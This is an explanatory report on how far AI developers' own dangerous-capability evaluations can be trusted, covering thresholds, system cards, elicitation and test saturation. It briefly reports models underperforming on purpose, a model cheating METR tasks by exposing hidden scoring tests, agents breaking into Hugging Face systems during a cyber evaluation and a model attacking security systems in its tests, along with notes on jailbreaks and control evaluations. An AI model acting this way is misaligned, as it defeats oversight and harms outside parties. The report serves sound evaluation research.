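# How reliable are AI developers' own dangerous-capability evaluations as deployment grows?

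## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and who runs it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology, through cyber attacks or through autonomous action. A model is the trained program behind a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's models are also called Claude. Companies that train the most capable models test them before release and use the results to decide whether to release them, to whom, and with which protections. Governments also rely partly on such tests, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts.

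A developer may test a model on a few thousand cases under fixed conditions. After release, the model receives billions of requests, many from kinds of users the testers didn't anticipate, and the tools and instructions it works with keep changing. It is far from clear how much the test results show about how the model will behave in that wider use.

### Capability, propensity, safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries. For example, if a school wants an AI assistant that won't play chess with pupils during lessons, testers could give the model a chess position and check whether it finds the winning move.

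They could also have the model play a few hundred games against a stronger program, on a computer where the model can edit the file that records the board, and count how often it wins by editing the file. This would be a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

The testers could instead pose as bored pupils and try to talk the assistant into playing a game in the middle of a maths lesson. That would be a safeguard evaluation. A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a capable model. Common safeguards include refusal training, a classifier (a separate program that screens questions and answers), monitoring, and restricted access.

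A dangerous-capability evaluation gives an AI model problems to solve to test whether it has skills that could be used to cause harm, such as fixing errors in a virus experiment or finding a security hole in a bank's software.

One kind of result can't substitute for another. The assistant may find every winning move and never tamper with the board file, so its skill at chess gives no estimate of how often it cheats. Nor does a clean record on cheating show what it would do if a pupil asked it to cheat. Even if it refuses every bored pupil, someone who finds a better way to ask could still get it to use that skill. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simple rephrasings of harmful requests, such as putting them in the past tense, got past a model's safety training.

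The same caution applies to reassuring findings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. This finding about propensity has no bearing on whether the same systems could help someone break into a hospital's network.

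The one exception, which companies relied on for years, is that a model's tendencies and safeguards hardly matter for a task it truly cannot do. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, explained this argument in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written around the start of 2025. He said developers implicitly treated low scores on benchmarks (fixed, scored sets of tasks) as grounds for calling a model safe. For example, a model that fails a biology quiz is not going to design a pathogen. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, predicted that such "inability arguments" would fail over the following year.

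He was about right on biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would help, but developers could no longer argue that the models were safe because they lacked the capability. The case for releasing such a model then has to rest on its safeguards and its behavior, which need different tests. Chan thought at the time that the field was "not at all" ready for this change. Redwood was developing what it calls control evaluations, which test safeguards against the model itself. Human testers devise ways a model might defeat the measures meant to contain it, then check whether the model could carry them out.

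### Thresholds, reports and effort

Developers try to decide in advance which evaluation results would worry them. They do this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. A developer's safety framework is its published set of rules on thresholds, tests and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

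Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets thresholds called "High" and "Critical". A model counts as "High" in an area such as biology if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards and security controls in place. It counts as "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must then halt further development until its safeguards and controls meet a stricter standard. Neither definition contains a number, so somebody has to judge whether a given set of scores amounts to "High". A few developers, including Elon Musk's xAI, have tied thresholds to benchmark scores. This removes some of the discretion, but the scores still measure performance on a benchmark rather than danger. Frameworks typically put no explicit figure on the risk itself, unlike the practice in aviation or nuclear power.

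Developers publish the results in two kinds of document. A system card is released with a model and includes its safety test results, though NPR notes that details of how the company reached those results can be scant. In a risk report, published periodically, a developer argues how much risk its models pose when its safeguards are taken into account. The difference matters because an argument can fail even when every test result in it is accurate. For instance, a capability score and a refusal rate may both be correct, while the conclusion depends on an untested assumption about attackers.

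Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In the chess case, testers could demand a move at once, or they could train the model on old tournament games, let it reason for an hour and take the best of ten tries. The scores would differ, perhaps by a lot. Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and hunt for weaknesses, is similar. According to Bengio and colleagues, what a red team finds can change significantly with the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools. So a published score depends on both the model and how much effort the testers chose to put in.

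### Why developers test their own models

The developer usually makes that choice. One reason is that only the developer has the model when testing is most useful. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, and outsiders can test those only by invitation. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. An in-house team can start during training and repeat its tests on each new version without negotiating a contract first, which is a real advantage when capabilities are improving from month to month.

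Developers also know things that outsiders don't, such as what went into the training data, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. They have records of how people used earlier models, which are the best available guide to how people will use the next one. A company can't simply publish these records, because they consist largely of private conversations.

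Hazards are another reason for secrecy. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, testers may have to lead it through some of the tasks involved in making one, and neither the questions nor the good answers should circulate widely. This kind of secrecy overlaps with commercial secrecy. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

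Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could also show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. Both reasons may well be sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text each one accounts for.

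For these reasons, self-testing is sensible, but it means that the party with the most money at stake runs the test. A bad result can delay a release and lose customers to a less cautious competitor. If the developer wrongly concludes that a model is safe, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. This ordinary conflict of interest can distort results without anyone faking a number. Staff decide how hard to try to draw out a model's capabilities, which cases to include, when to stop, and whether a borderline score counts as "High". Slightly favouring the convenient answer at each step could add up to a large error that readers of the system card couldn't detect.

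Companies can fairly reply that they sometimes publish results that are inconvenient to them. The 2025 releases with added safeguards are an example, because a company that cared only about shipping could have interpreted the same ambiguous biology results as not requiring them. Developers also have reason to want accurate results, since they run the models on their own computers before anyone else does. But there is no way to confirm that developers usually act this way. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable, and no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks. Outside evaluators review some models, but they depend on the developers for access.

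### Three ways to count deployment

Deployment scale is how much a model is used, both inside and outside the company, measured in requests, users or running agents. These counts can change independently, and each affects risk differently.

The number of requests matters because each one is another chance for a rare failure. Companies more often publish a proxy, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) they process. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on stage that October that traffic through the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models, had grown from 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 to 6 billion. A later OpenAI page puts it above 15 billion. If an average request took 10,000 tokens, an assumption made only for scale, that would be more than two billion requests a day, not counting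 ChatGPT conversations.

The number of users matters because people differ in their intentions and ideas. Among a million people, a few will try something no tester thought of, and a few of those will mean harm, while a million requests from one company's invoicing software are much alike. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and over 800 million by October. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, dated 29 September 2026, refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include users of products other than ChatGPT. If the figure covers ChatGPT alone, its weekly users increased 2.4-fold in eighteen months.

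Agents are models that work through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little supervision. The number running at once matters because agents can act faster than people can watch them and can affect one another. Much of the growth in their use is out of public sight. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes, among other things, regular figures on how well a company oversees its own agents. Soni reported Anthropic's main figures for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total.

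A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checking, and that about 50 a week reach a person. All of this use took place inside one company. A developer can multiply its deployment without releasing anything, so a test meant only to inform a release decision may come after much of the exposure has begun.

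### Right on the day, and right later

We can ask whether any test result was right about the model when the test was run, and whether it still holds when the model is used far more and under different conditions.

An evaluation can give a wrong result for reasons unrelated to the scale of deployment. Multiple-choice questions can inflate scores because they let models use shortcuts. Models can also perform worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. The natural remedies are better test design and trying harder to draw out a model's full capabilities.

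A test can also be accurate when it is run and still mislead later. If the school's testers see no cheating in 300 chess games, they know much less about a million games with new pupils and new software than about those 300. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study, covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. In another study, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. More care in the original test might not have caught either problem. Catching such problems requires evidence from use, or a sound argument for extrapolating from a small sample to a very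 large one, which in turn requires the original test to be accurate.

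## How do developers get from test results to a release decision?

A developer that wants to release a model has to argue from scores on a few tests that the release won't add much to the risk of a catastrophe. It first describes who might cause harm and how (the threat model) and sets a threshold. It then picks tasks that can stand in for the harmful activity, tries to get the model's best work on them, and decides what the scores mean. If the model looks dangerous, the developer tests the safeguards. Finally, it states how much risk remains. Each step rests on an assumption, and a good result at one step can't make up for a false assumption at another.

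Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk is a good example because the company has published most of the steps. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, covers one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those restrictions, and only a few vetted partners can use it. Anthropic treated the model as having reached its threshold for help with known weapons, CB-1, but judged that it had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, CB-2.

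### From a threat to a score

A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

Both definitions depend on Anthropic having correctly identified who might do the harm and what now stops them. This matters most for CB-2, which treats scarce expertise as the main barrier. A model that only makes an existing team of experts faster doesn't meet the CB-2 threshold. Mythos 5 fell below it, even though Anthropic thinks the model can probably speed up such a team and would "materially increase their chances of success" at developing a novel biological weapon.

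Anthropic had recently reworded that threshold. In *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, quotes the new wording from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May. ConductAtlas describes the old wording as focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the change a clarification and said its earlier arguments that models fell short of the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

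That may be true, but a model that falls short of the new wording might still have met the old one. What Anthropic found in Mythos 5 sounds much closer to helping expert-backed teams than to replacing a world-leading specialist. A threshold is only useful as an advance commitment if its meaning stays the same, and here Anthropic both has to obey the threshold and decides what it meant.

Developers can't ethically test whether a model helps people make a weapon by having them make one, so Anthropic used indirect tests. Some were automated, including virology questions with images and two tasks from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics that involve predicting how biological sequences behave. Anthropic also had experts red-team the model and ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it. In the biological trial, five teams of three worked with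 the model on a catastrophic scenario. In the chemical trial, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet.

The strongest sign of CB-2 capability came from an exercise about protecting crops. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imagined plant disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, and Anthropic thought this suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that plans of this kind would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

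The result fits the view that the model closed the gap between generalists and specialists, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it. Anthropic describes no pair that worked without the model, so the specialists may not have had much advantage on this problem to begin with. There were also only six pairs, and if generalists and specialists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by luck. The result also can't rule out a real advantage for specialists on other problems.

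Relying on any of these tasks means assuming that success on the stand-in goes with success at the real thing, but a model could succeed at either one and fail at the other. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, so a plan that impressed the graders might be useless. It also gave less weight to the impressive scores because, it argued, AI systems tend to do worse in practice than on well-specified tests. The company said it knew this effect best from software engineering but believed the effect holds in biology too. It may be right, but this is a rule of thumb taken largely from another field, and it favours release.

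Developers who rely on a score also assume that the testers got about as much out of the model as a determined user could, which is often doubtful. Anthropic used an earlier version that hadn't been trained to refuse requests for the expert red teams and the uplift trials. It didn't compare that version directly with the final model, but expected the two to be about equally capable.

### What the scores count for

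Anthropic sets marks for what it considers notable performance on each automated test. The model's results fell on both sides of them.

| Automated test | Relevant threshold | Mark for notable performance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Long virology task 2 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.56 |
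| Getting past checks on DNA orders | CB-1 | Set number of successes | Missed |
| RNA sequence prediction and design | CB-2 | Better than 75% of human participants | Passed |
| Predicting whether altered viral shells assemble | CB-2 | Better than a standard protein model | Passed |

Anthropic doesn't treat any of these marks as decisive. It put the model over the CB-1 threshold even though the model missed two of the CB-1 marks, and under the CB-2 threshold even though the model passed the marks on both CB-2 tests. The company regards the CB-2 tests as early indicators, meaning that a dangerous model would have to pass them but that passing isn't enough to show a model is dangerous.

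The burden of proof also differs between the two thresholds. Anthropic had been unable to rule out CB-1 for weaker models, so it assumed that this model had crossed that threshold unless strong evidence showed otherwise. For CB-2, it weighed the evidence on each side and found a stronger case that the model had not crossed the threshold. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. In the biological uplift trial, none of the five teams produced a plan free of critical gaps.

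These reasons are sensible, but another seems weaker. Anthropic said that getting the best scientific work out of the model still takes a lot of scientific expertise and skill with language models. That is an obstacle for someone working alone with a biology degree, but CB-2 is about a well-resourced team, which could hire people with both.

Interpreting the scores depends on people weighing them consistently and without favouring the convenient answer. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Readers can check the definitions, marks, published scores and panel sizes, and consider whether the stated reasons fit the threat model, but they can't check how Anthropic weighed the evidence or inspect the weapon plans that reviewers rated, which Anthropic has good reason not to publish.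 Another careful person might have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Anthropic comes close to conceding this, since it placed the model "near the border" and called the judgement much less clear than for previous models.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on later models. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, repeats the judgement "with some uncertainty", although Mythos 5.1 came out ahead on most of the company's life-science benchmarks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Each verdict may well be right, but Anthropic's June assessment doesn't name a result that would have put the model over the CB-2 threshold, so it's difficult to tell how much closer the later models came.

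### How OpenAI reached the opposite verdict on Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra, in cybersecurity rather than biology. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that, after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026).

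A model meets the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data. It therefore built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined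 them into working attacks.

Cybersecurity tests are much closer to the real harm than biology tests are. Testers can run an attack against a real browser on an isolated machine and see whether it works, but nobody can do the equivalent with a novel pathogen. This may explain much of why OpenAI could reach a firm verdict within a month while Anthropic had to weigh expert opinions.

OpenAI still had to judge whether the model met the Critical threshold. The threshold refers to many critical systems, while the expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI took the cautious option and treated the model as Critical, a classification that requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

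### From "the model cannot do it" to "the safeguards will stop it"

OpenAI wrote when announcing version 2 of its Preparedness Framework that safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place", which changes the kind of claim the developer has to defend.

If a model truly can't help make a weapon, it can't do so however many people use it. The amount of use still matters a little to a claim that a model lacks this ability, because more users may find better ways of drawing out what it can do. It matters far more to a claim about safeguards, because every attempt to get past them is another chance for them to fail.

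OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which an attacker gets *n* attempts to jailbreak the model, meaning to trick it into giving harmful help. The model passes only if every attempt fails. If each attempt independently has the same small probability *p* of succeeding, the model's chance of passing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 90% for 100 attempts and less than 1% for 5,000. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed, while developers can block the methods they discover.

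OpenAI's results on prompt injection are a real example of this. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an agent. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attack queries and Astra resisted 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. But if attackers made eighteen times as many attempts, about as many would succeed as before. The test attacks came from automated attackers, so the rate in real use could be quite different.

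Getting past the safeguards once doesn't always lead to a catastrophe. Building a weapon takes many steps, and someone who needs the model's help with most of them has to get past the safeguards repeatedly without attracting attention. But someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, avoids the classifiers entirely. Anthropic wrote that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, but it did not think such states were currently prioritizing this.

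Anthropic's defences against CB-1 misuse include real-time classifiers, a bounty for outsiders who find weaknesses, quick responses to new jailbreaks and security against theft. Although it judged the model below CB-2, it also gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research. With these measures in place, it called the risk from known weapons low but not negligible. It called the risk from novel weapons low, but higher than for any previous model and with "significant uncertainty".

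Statements like these assume that all the earlier steps hold at once and that readers share the company's idea of "low", which has no number attached. Anthropic also left its full review of the safeguards against novel weapons to a later risk report, so customers had Fable 5 before the complete argument was public.

### Results with and without safeguards

To judge this kind of argument, a reader needs to know both how dangerous the model would be without safeguards and how well the safeguards work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most companies reported only one or the other. The researchers tested four models, now old, on chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be attacker might make and counted how often each model complied.

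OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75% of the mild questions correctly, so a capability test alone would have rated them about the same. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. The study demonstrates how much a reader can miss with only one of the two results. It doesn't measure real danger, because the team had no access to versions of the models without safeguards and chose its cut-offs arbitrarily.

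Reporting has improved since then. Anthropic states whether each test used Mythos 5, to show the underlying capability, or Fable 5, to show what ordinary users get. OpenAI notes that Astra's published cyber scores come from less restricted access than the default. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test requests are deliberately hard, so the 8.5% figure should not be read as the share of harmful requests that succeed in real use. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's system card also leave out the classifiers that protect the released product. They therefore measure one layer of the defence, while the case for release depends on all the layers together. A more useful measurement would be how often a skilled attacker gets through the complete system, and how that rate changes with the number of attempts.

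### Do the reports support their claims?

Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers published strong scores and then called their models safe without explaining why. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI still reported that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, without explaining how it had decided this. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities and offered six multiple-choice results with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies' tests brought out too little of what their models could do. He asked the companies to explain how they interpret their results and what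 would change their minds.

The June 2026 card meets the first of these requests fairly well. Anthropic lists the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2, then gives its reasons for concluding that it had not, and admits that the decision was close. The card does much less to meet the second request, because it explains why Anthropic placed this model below CB-2 but not what a model would have to do to reach it.

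Published tests have come to matter less on some questions. Recent Claude models had beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company stopped relying on those tests to judge whether a model had reached its threshold for automating that research. For Mythos 5, it relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, supported by unpublished internal measures. It published five examples of the model's mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses, which provide some evidence beyond the company's assurance, although the company chose which examples to show.

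In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained about this pattern with an earlier model, arguing that if a model aces every test for a capability, the developer should either presume the model has it or find better tests. Anthropic follows this rule for CB-1, where it presumes the model has the capability. It doesn't really follow the rule for AI research, where personal judgement replaced tests that had become too easy for the models.

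For Astra, the criticism applies to the safeguards rather than the capability scores. OpenAI had declared the model dangerous, so nobody could accuse it of explaining away high scores, but it then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. It wrote that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and reported a refusal rate of 91.5%, but didn't say in that announcement what rate would have been too low. A further difficulty is that Anthropic, by its own account, may give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold when it already has the safeguards that threshold requires, because its conclusion then depends less on the answer. This is reasonable as long as it publishes more evidence on the safeguards to compensate.

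### The case for imperfect assessments

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended developers' early safety commitments by arguing that nobody yet knew how to supply the rigour critics wanted. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on risk because they study a limited set of ways in which a reactor core might be damaged. AI's risks are much wider and vaguer, and the systems that would pose the worst of them didn't exist yet. Building a mature discipline could take decades. He thought it better for companies to publish rough commitments, try them out and revise them, much as they do with their products. He suggested that critics look less at the lack of rigour and more at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

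The 2026 record is fairly good by that standard. Anthropic had estimated the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions as "very low". In September it raised that estimate to "low", saying that recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its behaviour tests, adding that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

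The analogy with products is weak, though, because a product's flaws usually show up quickly and do limited damage, so the company can fix them after release. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the failure might come to light only when that person uses it. Karnofsky acknowledged part of this problem when he wrote that solid answers might not arrive until dangerous systems already existed. Revision can also loosen a standard as easily as tighten it, and the rewording of CB-2 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which has happened.

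### Can an internal test stop a release?

Evaluations matter little if developers ignore the results. Stein-Perlman suspected that they largely did, and wrote in 2025 that he didn't expect evaluations to affect decisions about safeguards or release very much in practice. The events of 2026 are partly evidence against his view.

When OpenAI could not rule out in August that Astra had Critical capability, it paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks later.

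OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI was responding to the break-in rather than to a test score. But it also required Astra models to pass new tests of their behaviour before staff could use them widely as coding agents, according to its system card.

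These pauses and delays don't show that OpenAI would cancel a release over a bad result. Astra did well on the test closest to the Hugging Face break-in. The test used the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and measured whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company would have done if Astra had tried in 5% of them.

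OpenAI was also under unusual pressure at the time. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the Hugging Face incident, alongside the early evidence about Astra, as a reason for strengthening the company's safeguards. After such an incident, a developer might act on a result that it would have explained away a year earlier. Outsiders also hear about delayed releases, but seldom about borderline results that a company decides to accept.

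## How can a test understate what a model can do?

Whether a developer is right to accept a borderline result depends partly on which way the test is likely to be wrong. Some errors push a score up or down at random, but a bias pushes it the same way every time.

Repeating a test reduces random error, but testers have to change the test to remove a bias. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts at a hacking task. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either side of 50%, and 10,000 attempts would shrink it to about one point. But if the testers stop every attempt after an hour, and the model would succeed 70% of the time if left to run overnight, even 10,000 attempts will give a figure of about 50%. That is 20 points too low as an estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

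A model can look less dangerous than it is because the testers did not try hard enough, the test had too few hard tasks, the model recognised that it was being tested, or it did badly on purpose. Any of these can distort a result before any customer uses the model.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get out of a model and what someone else could get out of it with better prompts, better tools or more computing power. Testers try a few set-ups for a limited time, but after release far more people try far more set-ups and share what works. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about only one testing configuration. It cites 2024 work by METR in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than model version on some agent tasks.

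In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured part of the gap for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. They gave six models 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, more than benchmarks usually allow. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space and submit up to 999 answers.

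Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points to the average score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields. But it added less than half a point on a medical benchmark and on a software one. The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems, so the 12-point figure is rough.

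The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any of the submitted answers was right. This is fair for hacking, where an attacker can see whether the attack worked, but generous for questions whose answers the user can't check. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added about 15 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct and about 8 when they didn't. A test with a small budget may therefore understate a model's ability more in cybersecurity than in biology, where checking a design requires laboratory work.

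A test can understate what a model can do by giving it too few tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens.

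An attacker could easily afford these budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a 50-million-token run at about $10 and the highest at under $60. For about 8% of its tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) had already found that a hacking agent could improve greatly with a small computing budget. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators have to repeat such runs over many tasks.

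The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, also affects the score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with a specialised one. Critics see the higher score as inflated, which is a reasonable objection when comparing Astra with its rivals. For a danger assessment, though, the higher score is more relevant if attackers could build a similar harness.

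OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends testing capabilities with the strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably have. It also recommends calling the result a lower bound if the score is still rising at the largest budget tested. OpenAI shares advice on elicitation with outside testers and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent.

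Nobody knows how much elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the goal as the performance a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort, but concedes further improvement will always be possible. It mentions two researchers who raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark up to twentyfold, partly by giving models tools and letting them reason step by step. A developer that had released a model based on the original scores would have badly underestimated what it could do.

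Testers may also have too little time to find everything a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that one of its standard evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers now get only days. They often share one connection to the model and reach its usage limits before they can run any large tests.

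### Running out of hard tasks

A model that answers every question on a test correctly may be able to answer harder ones, but the test can't show how much harder. Dangerous-capability evaluations increasingly have this problem, called saturation.

METR's time horizons show how understating a model's ability affects the numbers. METR gives each model 228 tasks, mostly in software, and records how often it succeeds. For a task that takes a skilled person *t* hours, METR models the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>). It then finds the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the results, as described in a technical post from March (METR, 2026). When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

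To locate *h*, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. But The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because when METR (2026) introduced the current set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

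With so few hard tasks, a handful of results can decide a model's estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on the full set and about 7 hours on the tasks that METR had kept private. The gap was mostly due to a few public tasks on which it did very well. METR thinks the choice of tasks often moves its estimates by a factor of two in either direction. To reduce this random error, METR would need more tasks, because running the same ones again won't help.

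In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

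| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
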